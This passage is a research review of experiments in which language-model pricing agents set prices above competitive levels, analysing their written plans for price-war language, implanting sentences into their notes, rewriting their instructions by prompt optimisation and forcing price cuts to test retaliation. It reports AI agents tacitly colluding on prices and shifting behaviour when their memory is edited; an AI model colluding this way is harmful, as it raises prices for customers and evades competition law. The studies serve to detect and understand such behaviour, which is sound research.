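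These results fit agents expecting retaliation, because a seller that can't see its rival's price, or can't see which change came first, has little evidence that one price cut leads to another. They fit misjudged demand about as well, because a table of profit by price makes the effect of the seller's own price much easier to read. They also don't rule out habit. Sellers with the full list repeated their previous price in 92 percent of their last 50 decisions, compared with 55 percent for sellers with a summary and no view of the rival, so the full list may simply lead an agent to copy its latest entry.

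The same researchers tested a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. The cost is 0.10, customers pay up to 0.36, and competition should bring the price down to 0.126 or less. Agents that saw the full list and the rival's price averaged 0.32, while agents that set probabilities from summaries, without seeing the rival's price, averaged 0.11.

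### Who the rival is

Prices also depend on the opponent. Bichler and colleagues returned to the standard market and tested the Gemini agent, with its full list of periods, against several kinds of rival. It scored 1.11 against a copy of itself, which is above the monopoly price. It scored 0.36 against Exp3, a learning rule that gradually favours the prices that have earned the most, and 0.21 against PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Against a learner that uses the rival's price to work out what every alternative would have earned, it scored 0.04, almost the competitive price. Each pairing had between two and six runs, so the researchers trust the order of the opponents more than the exact scores. The order is still enough to show that a claim that this model colludes is incomplete unless it specifies the opponent.

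In one pairing, the opponent charged a constant 1.94, roughly the monopoly price. The agent scored 0.44, which corresponds to a price of 1.67. According to the demand formula, this is the most profitable price against a constant 1.94. Against a copy of itself, however, the agent stayed near or above the monopoly price. Neither a fixed habit nor a general reluctance to take another seller's customers would explain this difference.

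This result doesn't establish that the agent overcharges against its copy to avoid retaliation. The agent may instead be misjudging demand, which is easier to infer when the rival's price never moves, because every change in the agent's sales then comes from its own price. There were also only three runs.

In another pairing, the rival opened at the monopoly price and then always charged one step less than the agent's last price. The agent scored 1.04 in two runs. Because this rival's price follows the agent's, the agent does best by pricing high, even though the rival undercuts it in every period. This is a practical example of the difficulty that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues raised in theory.

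### Four sellers from four companies

Real competitors may buy their pricing tools from different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* therefore mixes models in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The models are the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The prompt is a shortened P1, and each agent sees the last 20 periods and its own notes of up to 80 words. There were 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. A selection:

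| Sellers | Average price | Position on the profit scale | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers charged the most and earned less than they would have by competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly level that most customers bought nothing. Their plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices and adjust when the gap grew too large. This market is the most collusive in the study if ranked by price but the least if ranked by profit. The paper reports no single-seller test, which would have helped separate poor pricing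 from strategy. The ranking is also weak evidence about the same companies' larger models.

Mixing models didn't in itself lower prices. Two Gemini sellers raised a market with two DeepSeek sellers to 0.73, far above the 0.24 of DeepSeek alone, but the DeepSeek sellers collected more of the gain. They charged 1.79 on average while the Gemini sellers charged 1.85, and that six-cent difference shifted profit worth 28 percent of the distance between the competitive and monopoly levels. The statistical support for any single mixture is weak after accounting for the number of comparisons. But the pattern matches the pairing of P1 with P2, in which the seller with the higher price also earned less. It also matches a single run by Bichler and colleagues in their market with identical products, where one agent held the ceiling price for the last 100 periods while the other undercut it by one step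 in a third of them and took 66 percent of the profit.

In all these cases the higher-priced seller tolerates being undercut. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers the figure was 18 percent. These figures include undercuts of a single cent, which give a seller little reason to respond. Even so, the two models whose own markets were most profitable were the least likely to lower their prices after being undercut.

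### A high price that no price war could justify

In the four-seller study, Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. They chose these prices before seeing any sales or rival prices, so the opening prices cannot reflect anything learned about the other sellers. In most runs, prices then fell for about 30 periods and stopped. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, prices stayed at 3.00 to the end. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

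The demand formula shows how wrong they were. With all four sellers at 3.00, each earns 3.4 per period, compared with about 8 at the competitive price. A seller that cut its price to 1.79 would earn about 54 per period until the others reacted. If they responded with a price war that brought everyone to the competitive price for good, it would still earn more than twice as much as before. It would be worse off in later periods only if the other three did something like sell at cost forever, making no profit themselves, and even then it would earn 2.7 instead of 3.4. A seller that understood its market would therefore have no reason to stay at 3.00 for fear of any price war its rivals had reason to fight.

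A price between the competitive and monopoly levels doesn't show whether the agents fear retaliation. If sellers are patient enough, the threat of a price war can support any price in that range, so 1.69 and 1.91 are equally compatible with deterrence. Both are just as compatible with habit or a misreading of demand. A price level can occasionally rule out a sensible fear of retaliation, as 3.00 does, but it can't show that the agents have one.

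## Reading what the agents write about price wars

To find out whether the agents feared retaliation, Fish and colleagues analysed the plans files that the GPT-4 sellers had written for their own later use in the 42 runs of the main experiment. They chose not to ask the agents to describe their own strategies because Manning, Zhu and Horton had found in 2024 that language models were unreliable at that task.

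### Finding and classifying the sentences

The first step was to split every plan into sentences, counting each list item as one. This gave 88,419 sentences, 49.0 percent of them from sellers with the P1 prompt. Only 239 contained "price war" or "pricing war", and 59.8 percent of these came from P1 sellers. These phrases therefore appeared in about 0.33 percent of P1 sentences and 0.21 percent of P2 sentences.

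A seller that mentions a price war may be planning to start one. To separate the two cases, Fish and colleagues used an embedding model, a program that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, here 3,072 of them. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treating each list as an arrow in space, one can measure how closely a sentence $v$ matches a reference $r$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

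$$\cos(v,r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The researchers wrote four sentences in favour of avoiding a price war, such as "A price war is a consequence we want to avoid", and four in favour of starting one. They averaged the numbers within each group to get two reference points, then checked which point each of the 239 sentences was closer to. 221 were closer to the avoidance point, and 60.4 percent of those came from P1 sellers.

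The method classified all 14 validation sentences correctly, but eight of them were the reference sentences themselves, so only six were a real test. The published scores also lean slightly towards avoidance. The four reference sentences for avoiding a price war average 0.14, and the four for starting one average −0.06. Because the dividing line is zero, a sentence halfway between the two groups would count as avoidance.

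The method has no category for sentences that do neither. One P2 seller's plan in period 30 begins, "In case of a price war, with the competitor pricing below our cost", and then gives the price to charge in that case. This is a contingency plan, but the classifier has to assign it to one of the two categories. Still, 221 out of 239 is a large majority, and the agents were clearly not planning many price wars.

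### What the rest of the plans are about

Fish and colleagues also sorted all 88,419 sentences by topic. They compressed the list of 3,072 numbers representing each sentence to 20 numbers, which kept half of the variation, and then grouped the sentences into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote a four-word label for each cluster from the ten sentences nearest its centre. The smallest cluster holds 2.5 percent of the sentences, about nine times as many as mention a price war.

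The cluster most skewed towards P2 is about undercutting the competitor, and clusters about exploring new prices also skew towards P2. The cluster most skewed towards P1 is about keeping the price within a range that has been profitable. P1 sellers also wrote relatively more about reacting to the competitor. These differences fit the higher prices that P1 sellers charged.

Some of the difference may arise only because the agents repeat their instructions. The P2 prompt encourages "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes", and in its plan in period 181, a P2 seller recommends "occasionally considering aggressive undercutting as a means of further data collection". The P1 prompt warns against undermining profitability, and P1 sellers focus on profitable ranges in their plans. The clusters show that the prompt changed what the agents wrote, but a seller can repeat its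 prompt without forming any view of its rival.

The warnings about price wars are in a cluster labelled "Avoid aggressive pricing; impacts profits". The appendix lists 20 sentences from each cluster, the ten most central and ten chosen at random. Only two of the 20 from this cluster mention price wars. Most of the others give different reasons for caution, such as lost margin or lost sales, and some warn against prices that are too high. A P1 seller wrote in period 42 that pricing well below the competitor "has not translated to significant profit increase". Under the demand formula, a seller whose rival charges 1.80 earns slightly more in the current period by charging anything between about 1.45 and 1.80 than by matching the rival. A seller that believes undercutting would not raise its current profit has a reason to keep its price up other than avoiding retaliation.

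The appendix seems to number the clusters by how strongly they lean towards P1. If so, this cluster ranks 16th of 20, nearer the P2 end. P1 sellers would then not advise against aggressive pricing in general more often, even though they warn about price wars more often.

### How much the counts can bear

Each of the 42 runs had two sellers writing plans over 300 periods, for a total of 25,200 plans. Even if no plan contained the phrase "price war" twice, it appeared in fewer than one plan in 100. P1 sellers charged high prices throughout, and in about 99 percent of periods their plans did not mention a price war. They may have expected retaliation without writing it down, but the count can't show that. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the number of sentences is small.

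The sentences are also not independent. The prompt asks the agent to "carry over important insights between pricing rounds", so one idea can produce many sentences. The two warnings in the cluster about aggressive pricing look like an example. Both come from P1 sellers, one in period 23 and one in period 24:

- "Avoid deep price cuts that could spark price wars and potentially hurt industry profits."
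- "Avoid significant price cuts that could initiate a price war, impacting overall industry profits."

The appendix does not identify the runs, but this may well be one seller rewording its own note.

This affects the comparison between the prompts. If all 239 sentences were independent, a gap as large as that between P1 and P2 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. If each warning appeared in three successive plans on average, there would be only about 80 separate warnings, and the gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fish and colleagues report no significance test for this gap and do not say how many of the 42 runs the sentences come from. They also don't report whether sellers that mention price wars charge more than other sellers with the same prompt. That comparison would be more informative than comparing P1 with P2, because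 the two prompts differ in too many ways.

The filter also misses some relevant sentences. In period 121, a P2 seller advised "avoiding intense price competition", which means much the same thing but doesn't contain the phrase. The count also covers only the agents' plans, not the observations and insights they wrote in every period. The true number of passages about price wars is higher than 239, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the missing ones would also favour P1.

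### Four kinds of statement

"Avoid a price war" can express several things, and they differ in how much they say about the agent's strategy. The published sentences can be sorted into four kinds:

| Kind of statement | Example from a plan | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of an outcome | "Avoid aggressive lower pricing to prevent unnecessary profit loss" (P2, period 211) | Almost any seller |
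| Prediction of the rival's reaction | "Avoid deep price cuts that could spark price wars" (P1, period 23) | A deterred agent |
| Conditional plan to respond | "If the competitor price drops, consider mirroring this drop" (P2, period 226) | An enforcing agent, but also a myopic one |
| Threat to punish | None among the 400 printed sentences | An agent that enforces on purpose |

To be deterred, an agent must both expect its rival to react to its own price cut and dislike the result. An agent that only dislikes the result has no reason to behave differently when the rival can no longer respond.

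The published warnings about price wars contain only a vague prediction that the rival would respond to a price cut, since a price war takes two sellers. They don't specify how large a cut would provoke the rival, how soon it would react or how long the low prices would last. A seller weighing a gain of 7.42 now against a loss of 11.46 in each later period would need at least a rough idea of these. A sentence such as "the competitor matches any price below 1.70 within one period" would be much better evidence, because an experimenter could check it against past prices. No published sentence is like that, and only the warnings about price wars contain any prediction of what the rival would do after a cut.

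Conditional plans are far more common, and two of the 20 clusters consist largely of them. Most are about a rival raising its price. Of the 20 most central sentences in these two clusters, 13 deal with a price rise or a high price, and the usual advice is to stay slightly below it. Only four deal with a price cut, and only one of those clearly plans to respond with a lower price, a "slight decrease". These plans describe a reward-punishment strategy poorly, because a seller that thinks only of current profit would also follow its rival part of the way up and part of the way down.

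Some plans even rule out responding to a competitor's price cuts. In period 119, a P2 seller wrote that price dips by the competitor "should not influence our pricing drastically", because they hardly affected its sales. An agent that followed this plan would not punish price cuts, even if it feared a price war itself.

The nearest thing to a threat is another P2 seller's advice, in period 201, to "continue with aggressive undercutting when the competitor's price drops". But the stated purpose is to keep a price difference and gather data, with no mention of punishing the rival. The absence of threats is not very surprising, because the rival can't read the file. A threat written there would deter nobody and could only serve as a reminder to carry out the punishment later. Threats were also absent when Tran and Yu let small trading agents send each other messages.

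*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises the original experiment as evidence that the agents avoid price cuts partly because they anticipate or "fear" retaliation. That summary relies on experiments that changed the plans and on patterns in the prices, as well as on what the agents wrote. The writing alone shows that the agents sometimes described price wars as a risk of deep price cuts, but not that they had estimated the risk or planned to impose it on anyone else.

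### Price-war language in other studies

Bichler and colleagues searched their Gemini agents' notes for a list of keywords. The list includes "race to the bottom", "downward spiral" and "mutually destructive" as well as "price war", so it catches some paraphrases that a search for a single phrase would miss. They calculated the share of notes containing each theme for each seller in each run, then averaged over sellers, so a note that one seller copies 100 times can't dominate the result.

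In the standard market, with the full list of periods and the rival's price visible, 26 percent of the Gemini notes mentioned price wars, many times the rate among the GPT-4 sellers in the same market with the same P1 wording. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the keyword list is longer and the Gemini notes combine plans and insights. But the gap is so wide that the difference in model probably explains much of it. Tran and Yu also found that GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation far more often than open models did.

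The Gemini notes also come closer to the kind of prediction that would deter an agent from undercutting. Bichler and colleagues describe sellers reasoning that undercutting, though profitable now, could lead the opponent to charge less later, and sometimes deciding against it for that reason. In the standard market, 82 percent of notes referred to the rival's responses. That figure includes both expectations and reports of the past, because a note that the competitor followed the last price rise matches the same keywords as a prediction that it will follow the next one.

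The agents' notes depended heavily on the information in the prompt. When the researchers both hid the rival's price and summarised the history, mentions of price wars fell to 0 percent, yet the sellers still charged more than the competitive price. Prices were almost the same when the researchers only hid the rival's price as when they only summarised the history, but 45 percent of notes had any language about the rival, including undercutting it, in the first case and 82 percent in the second. The amount of strategic language is therefore a poor guide to the price. The drop in language about the rival may only reflect that a seller has less to write about a rival whose price it can't see.

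The researchers read 66 randomly chosen keyword matches and judged 58 of them correct, including all six for price wars. They did not estimate how many relevant passages the keywords miss, and they caution that the list measures wording, not intent.

Tran and Yu used another language model to label their agents' notes, then checked its labels against those from two stronger models, a keyword search and two people who each labelled 100 notes. The two people agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.98, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But the model's labels were weak for inferences about the rival, the category that matters most for deterrence. Detecting automatically that an agent has drawn a conclusion about how its rival behaves is much harder than counting words about price wars.

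### Where the language may come from

Business writing is an obvious possible source of the agents' language about price wars, and the plans contain good evidence of its influence. The second most P1-heavy cluster is about reducing production costs, although the agent cannot change its costs. One P1 seller planned to "coordinate with the production team", which does not exist. Others scheduled weekly or monthly reviews in a market without weeks or months, or wanted to preserve customers' trust, although a formula determines demand. GPT-4 evidently fills its plans with what a pricing manager might write, whether or not it applies. "Avoid a price war" would fit naturally into such a document, as would concern for "industry profits", which is odd for a seller told to maximise its own profit and not shown its rival's.

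Human managers express similar views. Fish and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, who grouped managers' answers to open-ended survey questions in much the same way. Managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how profitable it was. The second group also charged less in practice, got into more price wars and earned less. Training text may therefore often advise against price wars partly because that is often good advice.

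The agents' warnings about price wars could also have come from experience in their own market. The agents often cited evidence for a claim when they had it. In period 189, for example, a P1 seller advised against going above 7.20 because of an "observed dip in profits" at higher prices. The five published warnings mention no price, period or past reaction by the rival, which suggests general knowledge more than experience. This evidence is weak because the researchers picked those five for their closeness to a reference point or a cluster centre, which favours generic wording. The other sentences may be more specific.

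Researchers can't yet trace an output to particular training documents, and OpenAI has disclosed only that it trained GPT-4 on publicly available and licensed data, so nobody can look up the source of what the agents write about price wars. Fish and colleagues add that the relevant documents may include antitrust cases and academic papers such as their own, in which case publishing more of them could make later models more inclined to collude on prices. It could also make what those models write harder to interpret. The first version of their paper appeared in January 2024, so a newer model may write about avoiding price wars partly because its training data describes pricing agents doing so.

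## Changing the written plan to see whether the price follows

Even if a seller's written warning about price wars comes from a business textbook, the seller could still act on it. Reading the plans can't show whether the warning affects the price, because the instructions or recent prices may have produced both. Fish and colleagues therefore edited the plans of their GPT-4 sellers and had the model set the price again, a method they call implantation.

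### The implantation experiments

A seller's only information is in its prompt, so an experimenter can return to any moment of a finished run by restoring that moment's prompt. Fish and colleagues did this for the 42 runs of their main experiment. For both sellers in each run, in each period from 2 to 13, they kept the instructions and the market record and changed only the notes. They replaced the whole plans file with one sentence and emptied the insights file so that it could not contradict the new plan. The model then filled in its form as usual, and they compared its price with its price in the same period of the original run.

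Three of the sentences warn about price wars. The researchers took them from plans by P1 sellers, choosing the ones closest to the reference point for avoiding a price war and skipping any that didn't make sense on their own. Two advise against drastic price drops, and the third against "constantly undercutting the competitor prices". All three give the risk of a price war as a reason and mention the harm to profit. Another four sentences, two from P1 sellers and two from P2 sellers, recommend undercutting, and one of these proposes to "test marginal undercutting" over the next few rounds.

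| Implanted text | New prices | Change, all sellers | Change, P1 sellers | Change, P2 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a price war | 3,024 | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Advice to undercut | 4,032 | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference between the two | | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

All six changes in the first two rows are statistically significant (p < 0.01). The prompt gave no sign that the new text was implanted, since it describes the files as the sellers' own notes from last time. After reading the implanted sentence, each seller wrote new observations and plans before choosing a price. Fish and colleagues do not report these observations and plans, which would show whether the sellers took up the idea of a price war or only the advice about prices.

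The p-values are only a rough guide. The 3,024 prices after a warning come from 1,008 moments in 42 markets, and prices from the same market resemble each other. The test treats them as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It also discards useful information by ignoring that each new price has a matched original. A paired comparison that grouped the prices by run would avoid both problems.

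### How large the effect is

In the smallest currency unit, a warning raised the price by about four cents. Fish and colleagues put this at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, which is the difference between the monopoly price and the unit cost. The monopoly price was 1.92 and the unit cost was 1, so the increase was closer to 4 percent of the markup.

The P2 sellers' average price of 1.69 was 0.22 above the competitive price, and the rise of 0.058 after a warning is about a quarter of that gap. P1 sellers charged more, so their rise of 0.020 is less than a tenth of their gap. These fractions compare an effect in the first 13 periods with a price gap in the last 50. They also describe the effect of adding a warning, which may differ from the effect of removing one. They therefore do not show what share of the gap comes from fear of price wars.

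The implanted sentence was the only one in the file, while the sellers' own plans averaged three or four sentences. A warning could well have a smaller effect in an ordinary plan, where it appears alongside other advice. But the researchers measured only the first price after the change, and the effect might have grown over several periods if a seller had copied the warning into its next plan.

### Why the warnings moved P1 sellers less

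Fish and colleagues interpret the smaller rise among P1 sellers as a sign of what they call a predisposition. They think the P1 instructions already lead the model to think about avoiding price wars, even though it seldom writes this down, so another warning adds little. They likewise think P2 sellers already lean towards undercutting, so advice to undercut changes their prices less.

The numbers also fit an explanation that does not involve price wars. The price difference between the two kinds of implanted text is nearly the same for both groups, 0.070 for P1 and 0.083 for P2. But P1 sellers had originally charged close to what they charged after a warning, while P2 sellers had charged close to what they charged after advice to undercut. We would expect this pattern if P1 sellers' notes had recommended higher prices than P2 sellers' notes, for whatever reason, and the implanted sentence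 replaced those recommendations. For example, P2 sellers planned more undercutting, and removing those plans would raise their prices even if the replacement never mentioned a rival.

The wording of the warnings may also matter. All three mention lost profit, and the P1 instructions already tell the seller not to undermine profitability. The warnings may therefore have added little for P1 sellers, whatever they expected from their competitor.

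### What else changed along with the plan

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of several changes, including emptying the insights file. This could matter because the insights file in the example prompt for period 10 repeats the plan's advice to stay 0.25 to 0.50 below the competitor. Deleting both might raise the price even if nothing replaced them.

They respond that the undercutting sentences pushed prices down. In both experiments they went back to the same moments, removed the same plans and emptied the same insights files, so the deletions alone cannot explain why one set of sentences raised prices and the other lowered them. Timing cannot explain the difference either. They implanted the sentences in September and October 2024, months after the original runs, but any change in OpenAI's service in between would have affected both kinds of sentence.

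The defence establishes the difference of 0.077 between the two kinds of text, but it does not show how much of it comes from the warnings. If emptying the files raised prices by 0.039, for example, that would mean the warnings had no effect and the advice to undercut lowered prices by the full 0.077. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but only a rerun with blank or neutral notes could exclude it. A rerun with the original notes untouched would also show any change in prices caused merely by asking the model again later.

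The choice of periods is another limitation. Between periods 2 and 13 a seller is still exploring, and its price can swing widely. The seller in the printed example charged 1.50, 2.00, 2.50, 1.75, 1.65 and 2.15 in its first six periods, while its rival opened at 3.75 and had come down to 1.80 by period 9. If prices tend to start high and fall, advice against drastic drops would slow the fall and raise early prices without necessarily changing where prices settle. The researchers implanted nothing in periods 251 to 300, which have the high prices that need explaining.

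Each warning combines a prediction about a price war with an instruction not to cut prices much or often. This is the most serious problem with treating the higher prices as evidence of foresight, because a seller that ignored the prediction and followed the instruction would also have raised its price.

### What the experiments establish about the text, the sellers' own plans and foresight

The experiments support the most modest conclusion well: the text in the plans file affects the price. With the same market record but different text, prices moved in the direction a human reader would expect. This rules out a completely fixed pricing habit in the GPT-4 sellers.

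The experiments make it likely, but not certain, that the plans sellers wrote for themselves affected their later prices, because the implanted sentences came from real plans and reached the model through the usual file. But a seller usually bases its own plan on the market record that appears next to it in the prompt, and the plan has no effect if the record alone would have led to the same price. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of language models bidding in auctions, reports that plans closely matched actions. When a plan named an amount, the bid was almost exactly that amount, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and the stated direction was right for 83 to 98 percent of plans. Plans and bids would match this closely if the plans guided the bids, but also if both followed from a choice the model was already going to make.

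A more direct test would delete only the warning from a plan that contains one, then have the model set the price again. Implantation instead adds warnings, and fewer than one in 100 of the original plans mentioned a price war. If each of those plans raised the next price by 0.039, the average price over a whole run would rise by less than 0.0004. Even if the effect lasted for ten periods, it would explain at most about 2 percent of the gap between P2 prices and the competitive price. Explicit warnings therefore cannot be the main reason for the high prices. Fish and colleagues conclude that price-war concerns are part of the reason. That requires most of the concern to have been implicit or worded differently, and implantation cannot detect unwritten concern.

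*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* would provide more material for a deletion test. It repeated the comparison of P1 and P2 with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found 1,610 sentences about price wars, nearly seven times as many. The study left out implantation because of the cost of the extra runs, and it treats its sellers' writing only as descriptive evidence.

The experiments do not establish the strongest claim, that the sellers charged high prices because they foresaw retaliation, because a seller that simply obeyed its notes would have produced the same results. Some models readily follow text in their prompts. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt of a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, without explaining it or telling the model to use it. Without the line, the untrained model had charged a median price of 8.60. With it, the model opened at exactly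 1.34 in about half of its markets, before seeing any price from its rival, and its median price fell to 1.55.

The line had an even stronger effect on versions of the model that had learned to keep their price high against a rival that copies it. In three training runs, these versions had settled on a price of 2.00, but with the line they charged 1.34 in every period. They had learned to charge the high price from experience of what follows a cut, yet adding only a number to the prompt was enough to make them abandon it. A seller's response to inserted text therefore doesn't reliably show why it charged a high price before. However, these models are much smaller than GPT-4, and they saw the line in every period.

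Evidence from a more capable model also suggests that a seller doesn't simply follow its written plan regardless of its goal. Tran and Yu restored a market in which two GPT-5.2 sellers both charged 1.81 and one had a plan to match any price cut. When that seller's goal was total profit, it matched its rival's cut in full. When they changed only the goal, to current profit, it matched about 40 percent of the cut, roughly the best reply for a single period. However, this was one market with four forced cuts, and the goal is itself a written instruction. The test also covered only the response to a rival's cut, so it doesn't show what keeps the seller from cutting first.

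### Texts that would separate obeying from foreseeing

The remedy is to separate the prediction from the advice. A sentence could state how the competitor reacts and leave the seller to work out what to do, or it could give the advice without a reason. The table lists some possible texts and how one would expect each kind of seller's prices to compare with its prices under a neutral note.

| Text in the plans file | A seller that follows advice | A seller that weighs retaliation |
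|---|---|---|
| "Avoid drastic price drops." | Charges as much as after the original warning | Reacts less than to the original warning |
| "The competitor has matched every price cut within one period." | No clear change | Charges more |
| "The competitor has never reacted to a price cut." | No clear change | Charges less |
| "Undercut the competitor, which answers every cut with a deeper one." | Charges less | Undercuts less than after the advice alone |
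| "Price wars are common among airlines." | No clear change | No clear change |

The sentence about airlines tests whether the phrase "price war" alone raises the price. The pair of statements about the competitor's past reactions is the most informative, because neither contains an instruction and they should move the price set by a seller that thinks ahead in opposite directions.

Even with these statements, a model could be repeating advice from memory, because business writing often follows a remark that competitors match price cuts with advice not to cut. A harder test would use a prediction for which that advice is wrong. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and the note reads, "The competitor ignores cuts of less than 0.20 and answers larger ones with a long price war." A seller that reacts to the mention of a price war would hold its price, while one that weighs the consequences would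 cut to about 1.73 and, if the note is true, earn 40.4 per period instead of 33.75. It could not calculate those earnings without the demand formula, but it would have good reason to try a small cut and avoid a large one.

The experimenter would have to choose moments when the new text fits the past prices, which are also listed in the prompt. A note that the competitor matches every cut would not be believable if the competitor had already ignored one. The comparison would also be cleaner if the insights file were unchanged except for statements that contradict the new text, and if some of the moments came from late in the run, when prices have settled. Letting each copy continue for several periods would show whether the seller keeps the prediction in its notes, and whether it drops the prediction when the rival behaves differently.

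### Instructions rewritten automatically for profit

Implantation changes a seller's notes for a single period. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) instead changed the standing instructions, using a language model to rewrite them. Two GPT-5.2 sellers competed in four markets of 30 periods each, in which customers' sensitivity to price drifted. Both sellers were told to maximise profit and explore a wide range of prices. They also shared a block of extra advice, which started empty. After each round of markets, the rewriting model read the records and notes of one seller at a time and revised the advice to raise profit. Tian ran three rounds and told the rewriting model to include only general strategies, without specific prices or secret signals.

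The advice grew more detailed with each round. After the first, sellers were advised to consider their price relative to the competitor's, confirm a finding before relying on it and go back when sales collapsed. The second round added advice to "ratchet" the price upward when the competitor's price drifted up, keeping a steady discount or premium. By the third, the advice was to be a "clear value option" below the price leader, avoid ties, stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results and stay with the best-confirmed range late in the market.

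Prices were above the competitive level with and without the extra advice, but they were steadier with it, including in four new markets not used in the rewriting. Total profit did not change significantly. Each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly profit by the third round (p = 0.0303), although this result would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three rounds with the starting point. Profits can move closer to the monopoly level without a higher total if sellers split them more evenly. In the standard game, sellers earning 41.2 and 20.1 are a combined 21 away from the monopoly profit of 33.75 each. If they split the same total equally, they would be a combined 6 away.

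Tian describes the evolved text as a set of mechanisms for tacit coordination, in which steady discounts let prices move in parallel, avoiding ties reduces conflict, and both sellers learn where sales collapse. Yet the published version, which condenses parts of the advice, mentions neither price wars nor retaliation. Its recommendation to stay below the leader resembles the undercutting plans of the P2 sellers, but here it accompanied high and stable prices. Much of the stability could also come from the rules about patience, since a seller that waits for two bad results before changing course will change its price less often against any rival. Testing whether the advice about the competitor contributed anything would require comparing it with a text that only told the sellers to change their prices less often.

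## Forcing a price cut to see whether the rival retaliates

Editing a seller's written plans can show that the text affects its price, but not whether the price war described in the text would happen. That depends on how the rival would respond to a price cut, and in a settled market no seller makes one. Researchers have therefore looked at what follows the small price movements that occur without intervention, and have also forced one seller to cut its price.

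### What ordinary price movements show

Fish and colleagues took the first approach with their GPT-4 sellers. They fitted an equation that predicts a seller's price from both sellers' prices one period earlier:

$$p_t = a + b\,p_{t-1} + c\,r_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

Here $p$ is the seller's own price and $r$ is its rival's. The constant $a$ differs for each seller in each run, so lasting differences in price level don't affect the result. The analysis uses only periods 101 to 300, when every prompt shows a full 100 periods of history.

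| | P1 sellers | P2 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price ($b$) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price ($c$) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

Fish and colleagues interpret the positive values of $c$ as a sign of rewards and punishments, and the values of $b$ as a sign that these continue for several periods. On this reading, P1 sellers, which wrote more about price wars, also retaliated more strongly. The P2 value of $c$ is only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

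Even if $c$ measures punishment, the punishment is too mild to deter a price cut. Suppose two P1 sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts to 1.70 for a single period. According to the equation, the rival lowers its price by about one cent in the next period and half a cent in the one after, or about two cents in total over all later periods. Under the demand formula, the seller gains 2.8 from the cut and loses about 1.1 from the rival's response. The equation only gives an average response, so it can't show whether rivals respond strongly to large cuts and not at all to small ones.

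The bigger problem is that even a seller thinking only of current profit lowers its price when its rival does, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit the rival cuts. If it always charged the best reply to its rival's last price, $c$ would be around 0.4 at these price levels, about four times the P1 value.

Tran and Yu confirmed the problem with gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to run. When they told it that only the current period's profit counted, $c$ was 0.21, twice the value for GPT-4. With the usual long-run goal and high reasoning effort, $c$ was 0.11, almost the same as GPT-4's, yet these sellers barely reacted when the experimenters forced a rival to cut its price.

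The equation can also miss sellers' willingness to punish. If two sellers would each retaliate against a price cut but both hold the same price in every period, there are no price movements to measure.

### Copying the market and cutting one price

In an audit published in October 2026, Tran and Yu create the missing price cut themselves. At the end of a run, they copy the market, including both sellers' price records and notes. In the copy, they make one seller cut its price for a single period, either by 10 percent or to the price that would earn it the most in that period. The seller still writes its own note, but the program replaces its price. Both versions then continue for several periods, and they compare what the rival charges in each.

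Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market could diverge even if nobody cut a price. To prevent this, the researchers give both versions the same sampling seeds, which fix the random choices. Both versions should then produce the same answers until the forced cut changes the sellers' prompts. When the researchers copied a market without forcing any change, the rival's choices in the two versions matched in 94 to 98 percent of cases for models they ran themselves, but in only 23 to 45 percent through OpenAI's service, which doesn't guarantee that seeds will work. The lower agreement makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them.

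Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the experimenters cut one seller's price in the copy by 10 percent, to 1.63. In the next period, the rival charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. The 0.18 cut lowered the rival's price by 0.18, a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

The baseline is a seller that maximises only current profit. It would charge 1.62 when its rival charges 1.81 and 1.54 when its rival charges 1.63, so it would lower its price by about 0.08, or 0.43 for each unit of the rival's price cut.

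In the period of the cut, the seller earns 36.7 instead of 32.8, a gain of 3.9. If it returns to 1.81 in the next period while its rival matches the cut by charging 1.63, it earns 9.8 less than usual, so one period of matching makes the cut unprofitable. If the rival lowers its price by only 0.43 for each unit of the seller's cut, the seller loses about 4 and roughly breaks even. Tran and Yu also measure whether each cut paid off, but for GPT-5.2 they rely on the size of the rival's response, because the profit figures are noisy and don't separate the two kinds of rival well.

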